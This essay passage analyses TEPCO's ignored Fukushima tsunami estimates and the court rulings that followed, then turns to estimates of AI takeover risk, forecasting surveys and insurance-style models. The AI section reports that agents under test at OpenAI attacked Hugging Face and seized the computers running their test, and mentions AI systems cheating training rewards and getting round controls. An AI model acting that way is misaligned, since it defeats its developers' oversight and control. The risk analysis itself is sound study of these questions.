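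TEPCO maintains that the 15.7-metre estimate was only a trial calculation on hypothetical assumptions, since the society's method did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima and nobody had agreed on a model of one. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact height but a weaker reason to do nothing, because the engineers expected any further study to confirm that a large tsunami was possible.

The figures reached different people at different times:

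| Date | Estimate | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | A 6% chance in 30 years of a tsunami earthquake on any one stretch of the trench | The public |
| 2006 | Loss of power if water reached 14 metres at Unit 5 | The regulator and power-company engineers |
| June 2008 | A tsunami of up to 15.7 metres | Muto |
| By mid-2009 | The same figure | Ichiro Takekuro, head of the nuclear division |
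| February 2009 | "About 14 metres", as something that some people thought possible | Chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and President Masataka Shimizu |
| 7 March 2011 | The 2008 calculation | The regulator |

Kaido (2019), a lawyer for the victims, argues in *東電刑事裁判報告会･いわき* that top managers had already heard about and approved countermeasures at a meeting in early 2008. The executives denied it.

TEPCO's view of what it stood to lose helps to explain the delay. In 2012, an investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the company's managers were concerned with the risk of having to stop their reactors, because of new safety requirements or a weaker position in a lawsuit, rather than the risk of harm to the plant's neighbours. A high tsunami estimate could lead to such a shutdown, so managers had a reason to ask for more study.

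Another company took a cheap precaution in time. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture, south of Fukushima, published a tsunami estimate above the design height of the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant. The plant's owner raised the walls around its seawater pumps to 7 metres. In 2011 the tsunami reached 6.2 metres there, above the old design height of about 5.8 metres. One pump still flooded because workers had not finished sealing its enclosure, but the others kept working and the reactor cooled down safely.

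### A thousandfold change in the probability

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent water 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep around Units 1 to 4. Shimazaki (2017), in *予測されたにもかかわらず，被害想定から外された巨大津波*, points out that this flooding roughly matches the 15.7 metres TEPCO had calculated, and argues that the government's assessment was therefore reasonable. Shimazaki, a seismologist, led the group that produced the assessment, so he has a stake in the question. The match was also partly luck. The earthquake ruptured an area about 500 kilometres long and 200 wide, much larger than the area in the assessment, and water poured in along the whole seafront, where TEPCO had calculated only about 10 metres.

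A later study shows how much the estimated probability of such a tsunami depends on which earthquakes the model allows. Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017), in *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, calculated tsunami probabilities as of the day before the disaster, for a point off the Fukushima coast where the sea is 150 metres deep. Their old model limited earthquakes to about the size of the largest on record, though it included the government's tsunami earthquakes anywhere along the trench. Their new model allowed neighbouring sections of the plate boundary to break together, in earthquakes of up to magnitude 9.6. They estimated how often this would happen by extrapolating from the known relationship between the size and frequency of smaller earthquakes.

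| Annual probability | Water height, old model | Water height, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 m | 16 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 m | 25 m |

The 2011 tsunami reached 6.9 metres at that point. Under the old model, the chance of this was less than one in a million a year. Under the new one, Sugino and colleagues put it at about 1 in 1,000, though the heights in the table suggest it was slightly rarer. They had the benefit of hindsight, since they based the pattern of movement along the fault partly on the 2011 earthquake, but the earthquake records they used to estimate frequency ended in February 2011.

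The change matters a great deal for a board's decision. One court put TEPCO's loss from the accident at about 13.3 trillion yen. Suppose watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have cost 0.5 billion yen a year and halved the chance of such a loss. They would have been worthwhile if the chance without them was above about 1 in 13,300 a year. Stopping the plant until it had a seawall might have cost 200 billion yen a year in replacement power. Even if a shutdown removed the whole risk, it would have been worthwhile only if that chance was above about 1 in 67 a year.

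At an annual risk of one in a million, neither measure is worth its cost. At 1 in 1,000, the doors are worth about 13 times their cost, but a shutdown is still too expensive. A director in 2008 could have doubted the new model and still had reason to buy the doors. Giving a model like it a 10% chance of being right would have put the risk at about 1 in 10,000, which is above the break-even point. The government's assessment leads to a similar answer. If a tsunami earthquake had a 1-in-500 chance of striking off Fukushima each year, and only one in 20 of them would have flooded the plant badly, the risk was again 1 in 10,000.

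### Four judgments on one warning

Courts have examined the government's 2002 assessment in several cases. They reached different results, partly because they were answering different questions:

| Court | Whose liability | View of the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 (criminal) | Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto | Doubtful that it was objectively reliable | Not guilty |
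| Supreme Court, June 2022 | The Japanese state | A seawall designed from it would probably not have stopped the 2011 tsunami | Not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 (shareholders' suit) | Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto | Reliable enough to require precautions | Liable for 13.3 trillion yen |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 (appeal in the same suit) | The same four | Not firm enough to require a shutdown | Not liable |

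The criminal case began because a citizens' panel overruled prosecutors' decision not to charge anyone. The charges included the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. According to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, the Tokyo High Court dismissed an appeal in January 2023, and the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final on 5 March 2025. The case against Katsumata had ended with his death.

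Some courts had earlier found against the state as well as the company. Power Magazine's *Japanese Court Awards Damages to Fukushima Residents* describes a district court ruling that both knew of the risk and could have prevented the meltdowns. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, with one judge dissenting, that the state was not liable in four such cases. The majority reasoned that the accident would probably have happened anyway, because the real tsunami was much larger than predicted and came from a different direction. The court did not settle whether the assessment was sound.

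Shareholders sued the former directors on the company's behalf. The District Court reasoned that a severe nuclear accident could ruin whole regions and might even lead to the collapse of Japan, so a company that runs reactors must guard against even a remote chance of one. It accepted that Muto could reasonably ask for a study, but held that he and the others had to protect the plant while they waited. It found that watertight doors for the main buildings and equipment rooms would probably have prevented the disaster. It set damages at what the accident had cost the company, which was about 7.1 trillion yen for compensating victims, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and related measures, and 1.6 trillion for dismantling the plant.

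The High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025. Hasegawa and Gardin (2025) put the award at $92 billion and describe it as probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit. The appeal judges asked whether the directors had enough reason to order the reactors to stop until protective works were complete. They decided that the assessment was not firm enough to justify such an order and would not have made the directors feel that the danger was real or pressing. CNIC quotes their concern that a shutdown would have disrupted the electricity supply, raised prices and had "a huge impact on people's lives and corporate activities". The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

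The two courts disagreed about the science, but much of the difference between their rulings comes from the precaution each considered. On the invented costs above, a shutdown was justified only if the annual probability was at least 1 in 67, while the doors were justified at 1 in 13,300. A warning far too weak to justify closing a plant can therefore still easily justify installing doors. This makes the High Court's conclusion about a shutdown easier to defend than its conclusion that the directors owed the company nothing.

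The District Court's reasoning has a different difficulty. If a company must prevent even a remote chance of an accident because the nation could collapse, there is no obvious point at which it may stop spending. The court avoided this problem in practice by choosing a cheap precaution that the company could have installed in about two years. It did not explain what it would have required if the only effective safeguard had been very expensive.

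### Delaware and the duty to monitor

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors who make a poor decision about risk are much less likely to be held personally liable. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most charters do. Shareholders who sue over a disaster therefore usually have to show bad faith. They mainly sue for breach of the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they consciously ignore problems reported through such a system.

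Such claims rarely succeeded until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had known of positive listeria tests for years. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems to directors. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and let the case go ahead. The parties later settled for $60 million.

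A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator had estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of some 45 years, or one every three years. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

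Both courts examined whether safety information could reach the board and whether the board paid attention to it. Neither had to decide how likely a disaster must be before directors must act. In 2009 another Delaware judge had refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee its mortgage losses, because judging business risk is the directors' job. Under these rules, shareholders would probably have lost a case against Muto. He received the engineers' estimate, discussed it and asked outside experts for advice, and shareholders would have had to prove that he did so in bad faith. The other directors might have been more exposed to liability if they had no regular way to hear about tsunami risk.

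### Brumadinho

In January 2019 a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, releasing a wave of mining waste that killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Unlike TEPCO's directors, Vale had a numerical limit for this kind of risk. Reuters reported three weeks later that an internal document of October 2018 put the dam's annual chance of failure at 1 in 5,000, twice the company's maximum of 1 in 10,000. Another internal document required staff to report any dam above the maximum to the chief executive and the board.

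The official record broadly supports that account. State prosecutors relied on Vale's documents, which listed the dam among ten in an "attention zone". Vale answered that the zone did not mean a collapse was imminent. A panel of engineers hired by Vale's lawyers reported in December 2019 that the instruments had shown no sign of trouble just before the collapse, which fits that answer. But the panel also found that the dam was steep, badly drained and full of loose, brittle waste that could suddenly turn to liquid. An outside auditor had certified the dam as stable in 2018 after calculating that it was 1.09 times as strong as it needed to be, although Vale's advisers had recommended at least 1.3.

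It is less clear how far up the company the 1-in-5,000 figure went. In March 2024 an appeals court dropped the homicide charges against Vale's former chief executive for lack of evidence, and prosecutors challenged the decision. That December, Brazil's securities regulator cleared the former chief executive but fined the former head of Vale's iron ore business 27 million reais for failing in his duty of care. Vale also paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission claims that it had misled investors about its dams.

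On cost alone, a calculation of expected loss would have made any expensive repair to the dam hard to justify. The internal document estimated that a collapse would cost about $1.5 billion and kill more than 100 people. At an annual probability of 1 in 5,000, the expected financial loss was $300,000 a year. The cost estimate was also too low, since Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion to the state of Minas Gerais. The company's limit was a clearer guide, but it could work only if someone had to act when a dam exceeded it.

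### Whether liability makes boards want the figure

Liability could encourage directors to look for dangers early, because finding and fixing one is cheaper than a lawsuit. It could also lead them to avoid putting alarming estimates in writing. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors often punished companies more if they had weighed a safety measure's cost against the lives it would save. Damages could even be higher when a company had placed a higher value on each life, apparently because jurors started from a larger number.

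TEPCO's conduct after the accident fits the more pessimistic view. Its first full report, in 2012, concluded that its staff could not have imagined such a tsunami. When an engineer prepared a franker account, the corporate affairs and planning departments fiercely opposed it, because admitting that the disaster was partly man-made would mean "selling out" former executives who might face lawsuits. But the public learned the details of the July 2008 decision only because of the trials. Okuyama notes that the accident reports did not contain the facts that came out in court between 2017 and 2019.

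Companies can also try to change the estimate before it reaches them. On 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami, TEPCO staff met officials who were revising the government's earthquake assessment. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had struck the coast repeatedly. TEPCO asked for different wording, and the officials added a sentence about insufficient data. Nobody was suing TEPCO at the time, but a regulator's examiner had told the company he might order it to act, depending on what the assessment concluded.

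The legal test affects which of these habits protects directors. The High Court's ruling protects directors who have only a weak warning, and a company can keep a warning weak by sending it for further study. Under the District Court's ruling, a study protects directors only if they take precautions while they wait. This gives directors a better incentive once an estimate exists, but it may discourage managers from commissioning one or telling the president about it. Delaware's rule partly addresses this problem, because a board whose minutes never mention safety is in a worse position than one that discussed it. But directors can satisfy the rule with a safety committee and regular reports that contain no probabilities. A 2025 change to Delaware law limits most shareholders who request company records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so a figure that stays in an engineer's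 email is harder for them to find.

Larger awards would do little to fix this, because the four men could never have paid a noticeable part of the 13.3 trillion yen, and the directors in the Boeing case paid nothing themselves. A regulator could do more by requiring companies to calculate the probability of such a disaster and send it to the board. The courts could then ask what the directors did in the months after they received it. Muto would have had to explain why he commissioned a study in July 2008 without also ordering watertight doors.

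## Estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI

The seismologists who warned about Fukushima had evidence of three past earthquakes. Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover have no such record to draw on, but several prominent researchers put the chance of a takeover, or something like it, at 10% or more. Directors of AI companies therefore face estimates that are far larger than TEPCO's but rest on less evidence.

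### What Christiano's figures refer to

Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member quoted at the start, gave several figures in 2026 that news reports often treat as measurements of the same thing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these numbers as a way of stating his subjective beliefs and said he had no model that produced precise or stable estimates.

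The two September figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years. Reaching 15% requires an average of nearly 6% in the second and third years.

In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the first, which he opened by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He would not put a number on "high", because he knows of no model or set of similar cases that he could use to distinguish a 10% event from a 50% one. But he guessed that if companies built AI as quickly and easily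 as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip".

A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (transcript in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is firmer than what he said. Even his September estimate of 4% would fit his phrase, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% when measured as a ratio. He told Patel that two developments in the previous two months had changed his view a lot, so he had probably raised his estimate, but his words don't show by how much. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi 2026), the developments were AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research, and data suggesting that AI progress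 had roughly doubled in speed.

The 20% figure quoted at the start, for AI making normal life impossible within a year, is the least secure. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) places it between two sentences from the first lecture. The published text has both sentences but no 20%, so Christiano may have said it at another point in the three evenings or in a different setting. The figure would be consistent with the 10% because it covers a wider event, which includes damage from a failed takeover attempt, and a wider event must be at least as likely as a narrower one within it.

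### Other public figures

Christiano's older estimates refer to different events. In Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023), he gives 10% to 20% for a takeover in which many or most people die, and up to 50% for "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. The second figure assumes that AI has reached human level.

Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said 10% over that period was not an unreasonable estimate. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two earlier statements by Hinton, one of 10% over 20 years and one of more than 50%. At the low end, a debate title listed in Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com”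 Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* gives the economist Noah Smith's "P(Doom)", a popular name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, as 0.1%. People who quote a P(Doom) often leave out which catastrophe they mean and by when.

| Who | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None stated |
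| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | The same | 3 years | None stated |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | 1 year | Higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | Not stated | Companies take the fastest, easiest route |
| Christiano, as reported in November 2026 | Perhaps 20% | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | None stated |
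| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | 10 years | None stated |
| Hinton, quoted in 2025 | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | None stated |
| Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | Not stated | None stated |
| Smith | 0.1% | "Doom" | Not stated | None stated |

Converting the estimates to annual rates reduces some of the disagreement. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, and Hinton's 10% over 20 years is about 0.5% a year. Hinton's rate is about the same as the insurer's 1-in-200 standard, although the loss here is human extinction rather than a company's capital. Christiano's November figure is about 20 times higher, but it is for an event that some people might survive.

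The AI researcher Gary Marcus doesn't give a number. He expects AI to worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but according to Antena 3 he sees no credible way for humanity to die out in the near term. A director could reasonably agree with him. But a director can't quote the figures above and call them too small to matter, because the insurer's board would treat a 4% annual chance of ruin as an emergency.

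A very low estimate in this field needs to be corrected for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed, as Ord and colleagues proposed. Shapira's guest, the entrepreneur Craig Kaplan, puts his own P(Doom) at 10% and thinks that networks of AI systems checking one another could cut it below 0.01%. If there is a 10% chance that the networks don't work and the risk stays at 10%, the corrected risk is about 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% target.

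### Taking an estimate apart

Christiano also told Patel he sees about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, companies will build superintelligence within a year, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. If people then had an even chance of keeping control, the risk of a takeover would be about 17%. That fits his remark that the risk at full speed is "significantly more" than 10%, though he did not present this calculation himself.

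Splitting the estimate lets a director see which part people dispute. An economist might doubt the one-in-three figure, because companies could run short of computer chips, but accept the rest. A security engineer might accept that figure but argue that people could still shut the systems down.

The parts also show how rough the totals are. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano said in his second lecture that he had given AI progress a 50% chance of continuing to accelerate two months earlier, and now put it at about two thirds, based on weak data. If a takeover depended on that acceleration and nothing else had changed, his 4% should have risen to about 5.3%. A rise to 10% would mean that he had also changed his mind about something else, such as how soon the acceleration would come. Alternatively, the numbers may be too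 imprecise for this arithmetic, as he said in September.

### Asking many experts

In 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

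The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine, as it does for insurance buyers when someone splits an event into named scenarios. A board that saw only one of the two medians couldn't tell that the wording could double it.

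Survey figures can also be mistaken for probabilities. According to Fortune, 36% of researchers in another survey said that entrusting AI with important decisions could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The 36% is the share of researchers who thought such a catastrophe possible, not an estimate of how likely it is.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran a four-month forecasting tournament in which participants had to give reasons and respond to objections. It recruited 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions about politics and economics, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They forecast alone, then in teams, then after exchanging arguments with other teams. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

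The superforecasters' median probability of AI causing human extinction before 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The gap barely narrowed after months of paid debate. People who agree on the evidence about present systems can apparently still differ by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction.

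### A change of format that moved the answer a millionfold

The institute also asked members of the public, whose answers depended mainly on how it put the question. When people answered with a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In another version, people first saw the probabilities of some very rare events and then completed the phrase "1 in ...". The medians fell to about 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

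That is a 750,000-fold difference for the first question and a 600,000-fold difference for the second. Neither version contained any new information about AI. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely and has to type a percentage will often type 1 or 5, because a string of zeros looks fussy. Someone who has just read about events with odds of one in a million will pick a number on that scale. Both people may think extinction is equally unlikely.

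The result fits the chemical-plant experiments on insurance premiums. It counts heavily against claims that the public either believes in a 2% risk or thinks the risk negligible. It is weaker evidence about forecasters who work with small probabilities every day, or about someone like Christiano who can explain what his figure consists of. A company polling its engineers could give each format to half of them. If the two halves' answers differed by a factor of a thousand, the directors would have learned very little except that their engineers think a catastrophe unlikely.

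### Building losses from scenarios

Insurers usually split a risk into how often a loss occurs and how large it is when it does. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, want to do the same for AI. Their starting point is a standard insurance model:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t), the frequency term, is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*. Each Z, the severity term, is the loss from one catastrophe, and X(t) is the total loss. In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate, and the size of one does not affect when the next occurs.

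Suppose that AI catastrophes occur on average once in 50 years and that the average one costs $50 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. The chance of an extreme loss depends on the curve for severity. The simplest one that Carpenter and colleagues mention is the exponential, which falls away quickly. The table compares it with a fat-tailed curve, a Pareto with a tail index of 2, that has the same average:

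| Loss from a single catastrophe | Exponential curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| Over $200 billion | 1 in 2,700 years | 1 in 3,200 years |
| Over $1 trillion | 1 in 24 billion years | 1 in 80,000 years |

The choice has little effect on the estimate up to $200 billion, but above that the estimate depends almost entirely on it. The insurer's actuaries had the same problem, but they at least had 20 years of claims to fit.

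Carpenter and colleagues think the trouble with AI starts even earlier, because nobody can list the events whose frequency and severity an analyst is supposed to estimate. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose that teams of writers produce detailed scenarios to move events out of the last category. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost, and both teams would repeat the work regularly. The two teams should stay independent, because a writer who had grown fond of a scenario might persuade an underwriter to give it a high probability.

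Their model is a US terrorism insurance exercise. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, wind speed and weight of explosive. Insurers had to estimate their losses on buildings, interrupted business and injured workers.

The exercise is a good precedent for the severity term but not for the frequency term, because the government asked what the bomb would cost, not how likely it was. An underwriter can count the buildings within 200 metres of a street corner, but would have to rely on judgement, like everyone else, to estimate how often an AI system will help someone build a weapon or will escape its developer's control. Carpenter and colleagues hope that detail will expose the implausible steps in a frightening story. It may, but the experiments on named scenarios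 suggest that detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is.

A list of scenarios with rough costs would help the directors of an AI company more than a single probability of catastrophe, or P(Doom), would. With the list, they could see which losses the company could pay for and which would fall on everyone else.

### Following a single path to harm

Some researchers have studied only one kind of disaster. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if companies also added strong safeguards to their models and governments made DNA suppliers screen their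 orders.

These are opinions too, but they are much easier to use. A director who distrusts the 0.3% figure can still learn that the experts expect AI to multiply the danger by about five and expect two particular precautions to remove most of the increase. People can also check whether the condition has been met. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests in the same year as their forecast suggested that one model already had.

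Other studies break a path to harm into steps, as reactor engineers do. Late in 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published models of several kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each model divides an attack into stages and estimates how much AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success at each stage and the damage. Experiments can supply some of these numbers. Carpenter and colleagues describe one by the RAND Corporation, in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with the help of a language model. The model made little difference to the quality of the plans. However, RAND tested models from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about those of 2026.

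A model of one path to catastrophe, such as an epidemic, estimates the probability of that path only. An estimate for all AI catastrophes must also cover the other paths, including any that nobody has thought of. The Reactor Safety Study had difficulty doing this even for nuclear reactors, whose designs were fully documented.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, supposes that an AI system is stable and causes no loss until some quantity, perhaps the computing power used in training, passes a critical level. The system then jumps to a new state in which the loss can be enormous. In this model, the chance of a catastrophic loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the critical level, so people could control the risk of catastrophe by monitoring the chance of a crossing.

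This holds only if losses are huge as soon as the system passes the critical level. In Perrier's working example, the system's new state grows with the square root of the distance beyond that level. If the loss is proportional to that state, the system must go a hundred times further past the critical level for the loss to be ten times larger, and a small overshoot does little damage. Perrier estimates no real probability, and he leaves open what the critical quantity would be. Researchers can use his model to decide what to look for, but a board can't get a probability from it.

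### The case against using the figures in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that none of this work justifies the probabilities in public debate. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it in 2026, adding that the new estimates were no more rigorous. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, everyone would ask for evidence. They think people have stopped asking for evidence about AI because a number looks like the result of a method.

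Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. The first is to count past cases. Car insurers can do this, and their answer might change by 20% depending on which cases they choose. For extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. That works for asteroids, whose orbits follow known laws, but no such laws exist for the behaviour of companies, governments and future machines. The third is personal judgement, and they do not think a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions shows any skill at predicting an event unlike all others.

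Christiano agrees that there is no model of the risk and no set of similar cases, and that any number expresses someone's opinion. He and his critics differ over what a government may do with such an opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that before a state makes people worse off, for instance by restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, it owes them reasons it can explain, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough.

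Their point about past cases is a little too strong, because early steps towards a disaster can happen without the disaster. Engineers learned something about meltdowns from Browns Ferry, although no core melted. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the software platform Hugging Face and took control of the computers running their test. Introducing Christiano's lectures, Wiblin summarises Christiano's view that the episode unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim at complete control.

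But such incidents aren't enough to determine the total risk. Suppose two happen every year. The annual risk of a takeover is about 10% if one in 20 incidents would grow into one, but 0.1% if only one in 2,000 would. The incidents are evidence of how often the first step happens, while the disagreement is about how likely they are to grow into a takeover. The blogger thezvi, who shares much of Christiano's concern, suspects that many readers doubt an incident could grow until nobody could reverse it.

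Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, who do not have to justify their decisions to every citizen. This is sensible for most companies, since a board that acts on a hunch about interest rates mainly risks its shareholders' money. It is less sensible for AI companies because, if Christiano is even roughly right, nearly all of the loss would fall on people who own no shares and have no vote on the board. Those people have as much claim to an explanation as people harmed by a regulation.

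### "Every decision implies a probability"

Defenders of these estimates reply that nobody can avoid making them. A board that turns down a precaution has acted as if the risk were below some level, even if nobody wrote that level down. They add that a guess is easier to criticise when it is stated openly.

A board can use the break-even formula to find the probability its decision assumes. Suppose that $1 billion of security work would cut the annual chance of an AI takeover by a hundredth of its current value, and that the board values the loss at $100 trillion, which is less than the world produces in a year. The work is worth its cost if the annual chance is above 1 in 1,000. Directors who accept the other figures but refuse to fund the work are treating the chance as lower than 1 in 1,000. Christiano's 4%, Hubinger's 1% and Hinton's 0.5% a year would all justify the spending, so the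 directors need not choose among them.

Wiblin quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose view depends even less on a precise estimate. Bengio considers "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly unacceptable, so he only needs to believe that the chance is not well below 1%.

The reply works less well when people disagree about the precaution. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thought might take six to 12 months. He worries that if they slow down later with today's security, a rival could steal the technology and race ahead. Someone who thinks a pause would give the lead to a less careful developer could accept his 10% and still vote against the pause. They think the precaution raises the risk, so they would reject it however high the probability of takeover. An observer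 therefore can't tell from a refusal alone whether someone doubts the probability, the precaution or both.

Needing a number does not make any particular number right, so a director might give Christiano's 10% estimate only a little weight. If there is a 1% chance that the estimate is correct, and the risk is otherwise zero, the overall probability is still 1 in 1,000. To get below 1 in 10,000, the director would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the estimate is wrong.

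But the same calculation, with a weight of 1%, turns the 80% chance of an alien landing into 0.8%, which is absurdly high. The weight has to depend on the evidence for the forecast. Christiano describes how training can reward AI systems for cheating, and he can point to systems that cheated. The alien forecast has no evidence behind it, so it deserves a weight small enough to make the product small too. The reply therefore depends on the evidence, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the argument to be about.

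### Scoring forecasters on nearer questions

Another reply is that a good track record can make a forecaster's opinion more credible. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but the same forecaster can answer dozens of other questions whose answers will become known. A common way to score those forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

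In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3% that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced a gold-medal performance. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Christiano had given 8% in a public exchange a few years earlier. He told Patel that his most obvious mistake as a forecaster had been to expect slower progress.

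When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range questions in 2025, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risk, so the experts' smaller errors about AI's progress are not a good reason to trust their extinction estimates more. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. That is a reason to think dangerous systems might arrive sooner, but it isn't evidence of what those systems would do.

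Some of Christiano's claims will be easier to judge. He gave a one in three chance that companies would build superintelligence within the year if they did not slow down, and the outcome should be known by November 2027. If they do not build it, that will count only mildly against him, because it would favour the forecast of a sceptic who had said 1% over his by a factor of about 1.5. If the companies slow down, nobody can score the forecast, because its condition will not have been met.

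Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens is an even slower way to test forecasts. If one forecaster gives a takeover a 10% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%, ten years without a takeover would favour the second by less than three to one. A takeover in the fourth year would strongly favour the first, but there might be nobody left to learn from it.

The most useful intermediate questions are about what happens inside AI companies, such as how much faster AI is making their research and how often their systems get round their controls. Outsiders can see part of this. Christiano cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, in which AI systems completed about 40% of the jobs acceptably by November 2026, up from under 2% a year earlier. For much of the rest, the public has to rely on the companies. According to Infobae, he complained that three researchers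 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish what they found.

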